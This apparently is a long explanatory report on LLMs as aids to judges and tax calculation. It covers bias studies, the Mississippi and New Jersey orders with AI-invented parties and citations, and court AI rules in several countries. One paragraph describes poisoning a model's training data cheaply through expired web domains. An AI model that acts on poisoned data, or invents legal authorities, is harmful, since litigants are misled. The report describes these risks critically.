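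To decide the milk case, a judge needs some idea of how long a reasonable shop would take to clean up. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions of this kind to 26 models from 2024 and 2025, asking each question 20 times. One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. The researchers also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the amount they considered reasonable and the rest the amount they considered ideal.

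The models' answers were mostly in the same range as people's. Patel and colleagues call this a success because a model cannot look up the answer to such a vague question. They cite Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) as earlier evidence that chatbots share some of the concepts people use in these judgments.

However, on most questions the models agreed with each other far more than people did. Nearly all of them gave the landlord 24 hours. At least half of their answers on the price of a permit for a demonstration in a park were exactly $50, while people's answers were widely spread. Several of the models' typical answers were also kinder to governments and companies:

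| Question | Median answer from people | Median answer from models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
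| Time an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Some of these gaps may come from legal knowledge rather than political leaning. US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and some states treat 24 hours as normal notice from a landlord. Most people have never heard of these figures, but a model that has learned them may well repeat them when asked what is legally reasonable. Legal knowledge cannot explain the gap on the carmaker question, since no law sets the share of profits that should go on safety. Patel and colleagues did not design the questions to detect political leanings, and they describe the result as preliminary.

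The models' answers were also slightly more similar to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other groups. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the average similarity was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women.

Uniformity may matter more in court than these small differences. The law uses a standard so that a judge can expect less of a shop with two staff on a busy Saturday than of the same shop on a quiet Tuesday. A model that treats ten minutes as the limit turns the standard into a rule. The survey questions gave no such details, and the models might have adjusted for them if they had been included.

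### Victims and famous names

Judges are also supposed to ignore much of what they hear. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for two biases that psychologists have found in people. One is the virtuous victim effect, in which people think better of someone's character just because someone else has harmed them. The models rated a student who lent her iPad to a classmate, who returned it in one version and broke it in the other. People rate the student about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate breaks the iPad, while the models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher.

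The other is the halo effect, in which an impressive job or employer affects unrelated judgments. Earlier research found that prestigious companies had to pay about three times as much as ordinary ones in discrimination cases. In Liu's version, four of the models made the prestigious company pay 1.6 to 2.1 times as much, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human figure. An expert witness's university affected the models much less than it affects people.

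Liu ran each prompt about ten times and took the human figures from studies of other cases, so the comparison is rough. The variation between runs is more worrying. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. GPT-5 was perfectly consistent in the accident case, but that case had a legal answer, while no statute or precedent in Liu's prompt determined the damages for discrimination.

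### Asking a chatbot what a word means

A judge can use an LLM for a much smaller task than ruling on a case, such as checking what a word means. American courts often interpret contracts and statutes by the ordinary meaning of their words. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had to consider whether installing a ground-level trampoline in a customer's garden was "landscaping". A girl had hurt herself on the trampoline, and the answer could decide whether the landscaper's insurer had to defend him. Newsom found dictionaries unhelpful and asked chatbots, which answered that it could be landscaping. The court decided the case on other grounds. In a separate opinion, Newsom wrote that he had first thought the idea of using LLMs "positively ludicrous" and was now "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

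Newsom tried again that September in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. He asked three chatbots ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. The replies varied a little but had a common core.

LLMs have some appeal as a guide to the ordinary meaning of legal phrases. They learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, and they can interpret a whole phrase such as "physically restrained", while a dictionary defines each word separately. Judges also already choose whichever dictionary suits them. But in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that a chatbot's answer is empirical evidence of what the public understands. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that LLMs are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

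One practical objection is that the model's answer depends on how the judge words the question. Newsom asked the same question ten times, which reveals random variation but not the effect of wording. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested that effect by asking ChatGPT five legal questions, each reworded 2,000 times, and its answers to every question changed with the wording. A judge might ask whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, or whether most people would call a trampoline installer a landscaper. Both questions are fair, but they could get different answers, and a judge who tries both can quote the answer he prefers.

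Somebody could also tamper with a model's answer by planting a false fact in its training data. According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen told a panel there that Google scientists had found anyone could do this by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains. The risk seems small for a common word like "landscaping", which appears in millions of documents, but larger for an obscure term in an insurance policy.

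Courts could reduce these problems by publishing the exact prompt, trying hundreds of wordings and letting both parties run their own. If the answers split 60–40, the phrase is probably ambiguous, and the judge will need some other way to decide. Even an answer that never changes can be wrong about what ordinary people think, as the 90 days of detention suggest. A court could instead survey people directly. Patel and colleagues' 500 participants took under seven minutes each, and at their hourly rate the total pay was about $700.

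### Agreement with judges is not the same as being right

Marking a whole judgment is harder than checking a verdict, because the reasons matter too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. With software that looked up statutes and past rulings, GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the multiple-choice test and Bielik scored 70%. Claude ran out of time after 30 of the 50 questions and got 20 right. None passed the written part, which required a full judgment. Their weaknesses included invented material, wrong citations and poor reasoning.

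All three models are now well out of date, so their failure is mainly of historical interest. The marking is still instructive, because the researchers also had GPT-4o grade the judgments, and its marks often differed from those of the official examiners.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, had LLMs play the judge and both parties in 100 Chinese civil cases. Another LLM compared the resulting judgments with the real ones on points such as who was liable, how much they owed and whether the legal basis was appropriate. Simulating the hearing raised the overall score by only 2% to 7% compared with writing a judgment straight from the facts. If the LLM marker is unreliable, a difference that small may not reflect a real improvement. Even a perfect marker would measure only agreement with the real judge, who could have been wrong.

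The same problem affects a result more favorable to LLMs. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares LLMs with 123 retired judges on sentencing. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the researchers suggest that well-prompted LLMs can sentence more accurately.

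A model whose sentences are close to the judges' average is typical, but it is accurate only if the average is. Suppose three judges give the same burglar two, four and nine years. The average is five, so a model that gives five years is closer to the average than any of the judges. Using the model would benefit the burglar, because his sentence would no longer depend on which judge he got. But if burglars in general deserve two years, the model is wrong by three years and the first judge was right.

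In a better test, experienced judges would assess human and AI rulings on the same cases without knowing which were which. They would still disagree about some rulings, as the judges in the split appeals did, but they could identify those that nobody could defend.

### One mistake in every court

If every trial court used the same model, that model's mistakes would affect everyone in the country with a similar case. Legislatures that draft with one popular model face the same danger.

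Suppose 1,000 shoppers slip on milk in much the same way, and the law entitles them all to compensation. If each judge independently has a 10% chance of getting this wrong, about 100 shoppers lose. Some of them will appeal, and their lawyers can point to the 900 who won. Now suppose a model replaces the judges and gets 5% of legal questions wrong, half the judges' error rate. If this is one of those questions, all 1,000 shoppers lose. There would be no conflicting rulings to reveal the mistake, and disagreement among lower courts is often why the US Supreme Court takes a case.

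Uniform mistakes are easier to correct once somebody finds them. An appeal court can correct the error in a single ruling, and officials can rerun all 1,000 cases, whereas people are unlikely to look for 100 scattered human errors. Whether a single model is safer than many judges therefore depends on how quickly people discover its mistakes, so a country that adopted one would be wise to keep sending a random sample of cases to human judges.

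Using several models would help less than it seems, because rival products can share a blind spot. The 26 models that settled on 24 hours' notice came from six companies. Where models differ, the outcome again depends on which one is used. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, argues that choosing a model has become "an exercise of legal judgment". The parties to a contract could agree in advance which model will interpret it, but the larger company usually writes the contract and could test the models before choosing one.

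At this scale, even a slight bias would change many rulings. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, Mistral Small, an open model that a court could run on its own computers, ruled for whichever side came first only 35% of the time. If a court always put the claimant first, then in 10,000 evenly balanced cases about 1,500 claimants would lose because of that order. Law firms could also test a thousand drafts on the court's model and file the one that wins most often, as lobbyists might do with AI summaries.

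The court could easily address the problem with the order by running every case in both orders and sending it to a human judge if the answers differ. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one in nine of the hard appeals would have gone to a human judge. This would not catch mistakes that the model makes in both orders.

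## AI in working courts: uses, failures and rules

Researchers who test LLMs as judges give them a tidy summary of the facts, but working judges must start with the docket, the court's list of everything filed in a case. The filings can run to thousands of pages. American judges usually have law clerks, often recent graduates, who read this material, look up precedents and write first drafts of rulings. AI has entered the courts mainly through this work, sometimes without the judge knowing.

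### What judges and clerks use it for

In the December 2025 survey of federal judges, 39.8% said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and fewer said they did so themselves (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Judges use the AI features of legal databases such as Westlaw more often than they use general chatbots.

The rules vary from judge to judge and can differ within the same courthouse. One judge in three allows or encourages staff to use AI, while one in five formally prohibits it. Another 17.6% discourage it without a ban, and about a quarter have no official policy. Nearly half said court administrators had not offered them any training.

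Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, uses AI for routine tasks and first drafts of orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Xavier Rodriguez, a district judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, uses it to build a timeline of a case before he meets the lawyers. His staff must ask him before trying a new tool and must check AI-generated content using Westlaw or its rival Lexis.

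Rodriguez's chambers also use a program called Clearbrief, which scores how well a cited source supports a sentence in a draft. Here the AI checks a person's writing, and its mistakes are less serious. A false alarm wastes a minute of a clerk's time, but a missed error may leave everyone more confident in the draft than they should be.

### One ruling, written twice

The best-documented test of AI drafting by a judge comes from a case about a 2021 Texas election law. Voters and campaign groups challenged about two dozen of its provisions, including a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of a mail-in ballot. The trial involved some 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Judge Rodriguez and his staff wrote 130 pages of findings in the traditional way. After publishing them, he asked an AI tool to draft findings on the canvassing restriction.

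In *Judging AI* (2025), Rodriguez describes uploading about a thousand documents to Merlin, a product that used the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He left out his finished ruling so that the model could not copy it. He first asked for a full legal opinion. The software produced 1,685 summaries and used them to write 12 pages, only two or three of which were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law, groups that were not challenging this provision, and parties he had already dismissed from the case. The draft applied the same legal standard as his ruling, but he suspects that was only because the plaintiffs, who favoured that standard, had filed more briefs.

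In his second, much longer prompt, he asked for facts but no legal conclusions, named the parties to discuss, set out five headings and required citations to the testimony. This time he got 10 pages that he called impressive, with accurate examples of what groups had stopped doing. A retirees' organisation, for instance, no longer accepted invitations to set up information tables while mail ballots were out.

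The second prompt also assumed much of the answer. It told the model to provide conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the groups' speech, but a judge who had not yet decided the case would need to ask whether it had. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to build some judgments and assumptions into the prompt. This did no harm because his ruling was already public, but before a ruling, the same prompt would have produced something closer to a brief for the plaintiffs. A careful judge could run a second version that asks for evidence supporting the state and compare the results.

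Rodriguez told Bloomberg Government that with AI he could have issued a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. He did not measure this, and he wrote the successful prompt after ten months of learning the case. AI still seems very likely to save some time. An experienced lawyer is said to summarise about 25 pages of testimony an hour, so 5,000 pages would take 200 hours, whereas Merlin summarised the testimony on one topic in seconds. The models of late 2026 are far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would probably handle the first prompt much better. But a better model given the leading prompt would write a more convincing one-sided draft.

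In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, commented on the experiment while deciding an appeal in the election case. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the public must not come to think that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools", in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). She was responding to a newspaper interview with Rodriguez, who would have avoided the criticism if he had kept the experiment secret. She was not sure that he had been discussing this case in the interview, but his article names it and explains that he had ruled before he ran the tests.

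### The Mississippi order

Eight months later the same appeals court dealt with a much worse example. In June 2025 teachers, students and parents sued to stop a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

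Much of what the order described did not exist. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in the roles it gave them. It quoted phrases, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law. It relied on declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) from four people who may not exist. It also claimed without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

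The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The court took the order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version, still dated 20 July. When the state asked the court to put the original back on the docket, marked as superseded, the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical". The corrected version cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a decision that does not exist either. The news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month.

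Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate in October to ask whether AI was involved. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Somebody published this early draft by mistake, before the usual rounds of review, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight". He wrote that he had removed the original so that nobody would cite it.

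Judge Wingate and the Fifth Circuit disagree about how open the correction was. The Fifth Circuit found that the district court had replaced the order without explanation. Wingate wrote in his letter that the docket recorded the removal and the entry of the new order on 23 July. Both can be true, because a docket can record a replacement without explaining what was wrong with the original. Wingate also did not mention the *Cousins* citation, which by then had been in the corrected order for three months.

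Every one of these inventions was easy to check.

| What the order contained | How a clerk could have caught it |
|---|---|
| 11 people and groups who were not plaintiffs | Compare the names with the complaint |
| Four phrases that are not in the law | Search the text of the law |
| Statements from four people who may not exist | Look for the statements on the docket |
| A court decision that does not exist | Look up the citation |

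Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printing would have exposed *Cousins* but none of the other errors, since the printed cases would not show, for example, who was suing whom in the Mississippi case. The second clerk could catch those errors by checking the draft against the complaint, the law and the docket, but could not tell an invented witness from a real one just by reading the draft for sense.

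### The Fifth Circuit's decision

By the time the case reached the Fifth Circuit, Wingate had replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court decides the case. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the state asked the appeals court to lift the injunction and to appoint a new judge, partly because of the AI order. On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the court did both. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least", according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026).

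The opinion rested partly on AI, but the majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It spent ten pages telling the next judge how to approach the case but did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which lifted the injunction and reassigned the case.

Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a political agenda. The invented quotations made the law look broader than it was, which helped the plaintiffs. When a judge misquotes a law in one side's favour, people reasonably wonder about bias, and the other side will find little comfort in knowing that a chatbot may have done it by accident.

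The court imposed no sanction on Wingate, although lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to disciplinary bodies. There is a decent reason to treat judges differently, because a judge who could be fined for a bad ruling might start ruling to please whoever imposes the fines. The usual remedy is for a higher court to correct the ruling, but the parties bear the consequences. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, and the teachers and students have to persuade a new judge 16 months after they sued. They might have lost the injunction anyway because of the ruling's legal errors, but they had no part in its false statements.

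### A withdrawn opinion in New Jersey

A similar mistake in New Jersey had much smaller consequences. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. According to a letter from Grassley (2025), the company's lawyers told him three weeks later that his opinion contained quotations they could not find in the cited decisions, included statements the defendants denied making, and got the outcomes of some cases wrong.

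Neals (2025) wrote in a letter to the court administration that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research and that the draft opinion had gone out before review. He withdrew it at once. In a footnote to his final opinion, he acknowledged that the court had issued a preliminary draft by accident. The final opinion reached the same result as the draft, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

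Neals responded by putting his ban on AI in writing. The intern had already broken both the judge's unwritten policy and the law school's policy, so a stricter ban may mainly teach interns to keep quiet about using AI. In both courts, the error reached the public because someone published an unreviewed draft. A filing system that required a second person's approval before publication would probably have stopped it.

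In both courts, the losing side's lawyers found the mistakes. They had the money and the motive to look up every quotation. Someone fighting an eviction without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice that a case cited against her did not exist.

### Guidance for American judges

Eleven days after the Mississippi order, the federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter to Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and advises extreme caution when using AI on new legal questions. It says that users should verify all AI output and that they remain accountable for it. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure is not required.

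It does not seem to settle where a core function begins. According to Wingate, his clerk delegated no decision and used AI only to gather facts from the docket, yet the order was based partly on fiction. Choosing which facts belong in a ruling is a large part of judging. In the milk case, a summary that left out the manager's evidence would strongly influence who wins.

The federal judiciary declined to give Bloomberg Government the guidance, so people with cases in federal court may not know what advice their judge has received. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has been more open. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains to the public how it uses AI and what safeguards apply.

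Binding American rules remain patchy. Rodriguez told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). New York's state courts adopted a policy in October 2025 that covers every judge and employee (Ballard, *A Code of Artificial Conduct*). Grassley has called on the federal courts to do something similar.

### Colombia and the European Union

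Colombia's Constitutional Court has gone further than American courts in saying when a judge may consult a chatbot. Its ruling came in the case of an autistic boy whose health insurer charged fees for his treatment. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena ruled for the boy and included several answers from ChatGPT in his written decision. The judge had asked, among other things, whether an autistic child is exempt from fees for therapy, and ChatGPT answered yes.

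In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found that the judge had not violated the right to a fair procedure, because he had reached his decision on ordinary legal grounds before he used ChatGPT. It also held that AI must never replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use it have to say so, check what it produces and protect personal data. The court ordered the judiciary's governing body to issue guidelines, and it did so that December.

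The weakness of this test is that usually only the judge knows whether her own reasoning or the chatbot's answer came first. A judge who asked the chatbot and then found legal grounds to match could write the same decision. Still, reasoning first is a good habit for judges to adopt voluntarily. A judge who has written down a provisional conclusion can ask an LLM to attack it, and will more easily notice if the answer changes her mind.

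The European Union regulates the software as well as the people who use it. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Developers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Courts must assign competent people to oversee the systems. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are exempt. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support a judge's decision but must not replace it.

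These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, whom they cover will depend largely on the word "intended". A company that sells an AI research assistant to courts is clearly covered. The maker of a general chatbot probably isn't, if it never offered the product for judicial use. The Mississippi clerk was using a general tool. A court that officially adopts a general chatbot to analyse evidence may take on the developer's duties. This gives courts a reason to buy specialised products, but it could also discourage them from asking what their clerks are using.

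### China's national system

Chinese courts have built AI into their procedures on a scale that no Western country has attempted. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that a national system was connected to the desk of every working judge. The system recommends relevant laws and past cases, drafts documents and flags possible mistakes in verdicts. According to the newspaper, a judge who rejects its recommendation must record a written explanation.

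The Supreme People's Court's information centre, which runs the system, claimed that it had cut judges' average workload by more than a third and saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours from 2019 to 2021. Chinese courts took in roughly 95 million cases in those three years, so the claimed saving is about 18 hours a case. Much of that probably came from online filing and remote hearings, which save people a journey whether or not the court uses AI.

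In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court declared that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances, and that its output is only for reference. China's stated principle is the same as that of the United States and Colombia. Shenzhen's intermediate court has since introduced an LLM system that covers 85 steps, from accepting a case to drafting the judgment.

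The requirement to explain a disagreement may matter more than the principle. Suppose the system recommends three years in prison for a burglar and the judge thinks two is right. The judge can agree with a click, but to disagree must write a paragraph that a superior may read. A busy judge will sometimes give three years without being convinced of it. A fairer design would require a short explanation either way. Requiring reasons for departures does, however, expose judges who favour their friends.

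### Judging the opinion by its quality

All these rules assume that a person should make the final decision. The law professor Eugene Volokh questions this in his 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*. He argues that if a machine reliably wrote opinions that persuaded us, we should accept it as a judge regardless of how it reached its conclusions, just as we should use a machine that reliably diagnosed diseases.

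Volokh proposes a blind contest in which a panel of experienced lawyers would grade opinions written by human judges and an AI in the same cases. The AI would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge. He expects courts to adopt AI gradually, first to interpret for witnesses, then to draft for judges, and only later to decide cases.

His proposal rightly compares AI with real judges. Wingate and Neals are both experienced, and both signed orders containing false statements. Requiring human judgment does not help if the judge has not read the order.

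However, a persuasive opinion can still be wrong. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the best LLM advocates won most of their cases even though their sides were assigned at random. A statement from an invented witness can also be very persuasive, and a panel that saw only the opinion would not know that the witness did not exist. The panel would need the whole file and both sides' arguments, much as an appeals court does now. This would make the contest slower and more expensive, but still workable.

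### What a person might add

If a cleaner claimed $3,000 in unpaid wages, an AI that passed Volokh's test could read her timesheets and messages in a minute and write a sound ruling. Critics of machine judges think she would lose something even if the ruling were right.

One loss would be the cleaner's chance to put her case to another person. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two law professors, argue that judgment in a democracy should be "role-reversible", meaning that whoever judges could one day be judged. A judge has probably been owed money and could be sued. This argument seems strongest in criminal cases, where a judge who sends someone to prison ought to have some idea of what it means to lose years of freedom. It is weaker for a wage claim that depends on whether the cleaner worked 12 hours or 20.

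Some evidence also suggests that people mind AI judges less than one might expect. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of imaginary proceedings. People rated human judges as fairer than AI ones, other things being equal. But they rated an AI that offered a hearing and an understandable decision as about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. These participants had nothing at stake, and a cleaner who had just lost $3,000 might answer differently. Human courts do not always offer a hearing either. US federal appeals courts, for example, decide most appeals on written filings alone.

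A judge's public reasons are harder to replace, because the judge who signs an opinion accepts responsibility for it by name, and others can criticise her, reverse her or cite her words against her in the next case. Grassley makes a version of this point in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, where he says the Senate confirms judges, "not computer software". A legislature could perhaps authorise an AI to decide wage claims, as it authorises officials to decide tax disputes, which would answer part of the objection. But somebody would still have to defend the AI's rulings in public and have the power to correct them.

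The third objection concerns how judges change the law. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick responsible when a wheel on one of its cars collapsed and injured the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer. Under most earlier decisions, a careless manufacturer was liable only to its direct customers, except for dangerous products such as poisons. A model trained on those decisions would probably have ruled for Buick. An LLM can write a good argument for changing a rule if asked, so the objection is more about authority than ability. Changing a rule for everyone is close to making a law, and a judge, unlike an LLM, has recognised authority to do it.

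Few wage claims change the law, so an AI could decide most of them without much loss. But new law often begins when someone notices an unusual case. If the cleaner was paid through an app that classified her as an independent business, her $3,000 claim might raise a question that no court had settled. The AI would have to recognise this and pass the case to a judge.

### The cost of waiting for a judge

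Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), he points out that human minds are also opaque, that officials often decide without a real hearing or full reasons, and that adding a person to a good system can make it less accurate. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one tested for accuracy and fairness.

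Huq's suggestion is more demanding than it sounds. To know whether an AI that handles wage claims is well calibrated, a court would need to keep having people carefully decide a sample of claims, compare the AI's rulings with theirs, and check whether the AI fails some groups of workers more often than others. Reading a few of the AI's well-written opinions would not be enough. Part of Huq's point is that few courts test their human judges this thoroughly.

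The harm caused by delay strengthens his case. While Rodriguez worked on his ruling, canvassers in Texas were unsure whether offering a voter coffee might count as illegal compensation. If AI could have saved eight months, they would have known what the law allowed eight months sooner. The cleaner has even less time. A decent ruling next week may be better for her than a perfect hearing in 18 months, because her rent is due while she waits.

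For small claims like hers, courts could offer a quick AI ruling to people who want one and let either side take the case to a judge afterwards. The employer should not be able to use that right merely to delay, so he might have to pay the $3,000 into court first. Whether the cleaner has a free choice would depend on the wait for a judge. She could decide how much she values being heard by a person if the wait were a month, but if it were 18 months, she would probably have to accept the AI ruling.

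## Turning tax law into computation

Income tax looks like the easiest part of the law to automate, because a return begins and ends with numbers, the form explains each line, and nobody has to assess a witness's credibility. In *Étude formelle de l’implémentation du code des impôts*, Merigoux, Monat and Gaie treat the French tax code as a mathematical function that turns a household's circumstances into the tax it owes. Researchers began turning tax law into logic programs in the 1980s. Programs that experts write by hand are highly accurate, consistent and easy to audit, according to *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024).

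Tax law is hard to turn into computation partly because its rules depend on one another. Bock, Molisee and colleagues explain in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) that American federal and state income tax rules fill more than 75,000 pages, and that one fact, such as whether someone files as married or single, affects thousands of later calculations. A section of the tax code typically states a general rule and then lists exceptions, some of which have their own exceptions. A section may also depend on a definition hundreds of pages away.

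Other terms have no fixed meaning. A business can deduct expenses that are "ordinary and necessary", and in 1933 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether this covered payments by Thomas Welch, who had paid the debts of his bankrupt former employer to win back its customers' trust. The court assumed that the payments were necessary but held that they were not ordinary. No formula would have produced that ruling, although a computer can easily subtract an expense once somebody has decided that it qualifies.

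### One rule written as code

Americans who sell their home can leave some of the profit out of their income under section 121 of the tax code. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, use this section to demonstrate Catala, a programming language that they designed for tax and benefit law. Its main rules, slightly simplified, are these:

| Paragraph | Rule |
|---|---|
| (a) | Sellers can exclude the gain if they owned the home, and used it as their principal residence, for at least two of the last five years |
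| (b)(1) | They can exclude at most $250,000 |
| (b)(2)(A) | The limit is $500,000 for a couple filing jointly if either spouse owned the home for long enough, both lived there for long enough, and neither is barred by (b)(3) |
| (b)(2)(B) | Other couples filing jointly add up the limits that each spouse would have if single |
| (b)(3) | Sellers get no exclusion if they used it for another home in the last two years |

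Writing legal rules in a form that a computer can execute is called rules as code. In simplified Catala, the limit looks like this:

```
definition exclusion_limit equals $250,000

exception definition exclusion_limit
  under condition couple_qualifies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

The first line is the general rule, and the rest replaces it for couples who meet the conditions in (b)(2)(A). Programmers usually put the most specific case first, but statutes start with the general one. Catala keeps the statute's order, so a lawyer can read each paragraph next to its code.

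To find the limit, the program uses the general rule if no exception applies, and the exception's value if exactly one does. If two apply at once and neither has priority, the program stops and reports a conflict, as *CUTECat* (2024) explains. This safeguard is useful because a conflict means that either the programmer or the legislature has made a mistake.

Suppose Nadia owns and lives in a house for six years, then sells it for $400,000 more than she paid. If she is single, the program checks that she meets the two-year tests and excludes $250,000, the smaller of her gain and her limit. She pays tax on the other $150,000. If she files jointly with her husband Tom, who has also lived there for six years, the exception applies and they exclude the whole gain.

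But if Tom moved in only 14 months before the sale, the couple fails (b)(2)(A), because both spouses must have lived there for two years. The program moves on to (b)(2)(B) and adds Nadia's $250,000 exclusion to Tom's zero. The couple then pays tax on $150,000, which comes to $22,500 at a 15% rate.

A program like this can still give wrong answers. The statute does not define "2 years", so the coders used 730 days, following a Treasury regulation. They also had to know that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap. A programmer who guessed wrong on either point would produce the same error for every home seller in the country, so Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a programmer and a lawyer write the code together. The program also takes as given the dates when the house was Nadia's "principal residence", so its answer can be wrong if somebody decides those dates incorrectly.

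### The same rule read by a language model

An LLM can read section 121 and Nadia's circumstances in ordinary English and calculate the tax without anyone having coded the law. If Nadia mentions that she rents a flat near the hospital where she works, the LLM may also recognise that the flat could be her principal residence and prompt her for details, which the program cannot do.

It can also go wrong in more ways. It might apply the $500,000 limit just because the couple files jointly, overlook the 14 months, or use an outdated figure. It might answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, and the working it prints may look convincing whether or not the answer is right.

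A current model would very probably get Nadia's exclusion right, but a whole return takes many more steps. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima et al., 2026) studies tax forms in which some lines depend on a chain of 30 calculations. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 30 right only about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

### How well models calculate tax

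A tax calculation usually has a right answer, unlike the scores that tax offices use to choose returns for audit, so researchers can easily check whether a model gets it right. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) introduced an early test called SARA, which consists of nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. In 276 of the cases the model has to say whether a statement about the law is true, and in the other 100 it has to calculate somebody's tax. A hand-written logic program solves all of them. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) left out the 100 calculations because GPT-3 handled large numbers so badly.

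When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it demonstrated the model on a SARA case, and researchers later pointed out that the answer was wrong. By 2025, GPT-5 could calculate 76 of SARA's 100 tax amounts correctly from the text alone (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, 2025). On 35 of the hardest cases, however, the best score in *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) was 44%, from OpenAI's o3.

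How a model reads the statute also affects its performance. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models search the law as a file instead of putting all of it in the prompt. GPT-5.2's score on the hard cases rose from 30% to 60%, while the score of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, fell from 34% to 11%. A tax office could therefore make a small model perform worse by giving it search tools.

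Some reported scores are too low because of faulty marking. LegalBench, a popular collection of legal tests, includes SARA's calculations, but its scoring program deletes decimal points, so a correct answer of $2,792.00 can become 279,200. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the program also rejects every answer when the correct tax is zero. SARA is easier than real law in one respect, because its creators edited the nine sections to remove ambiguity.

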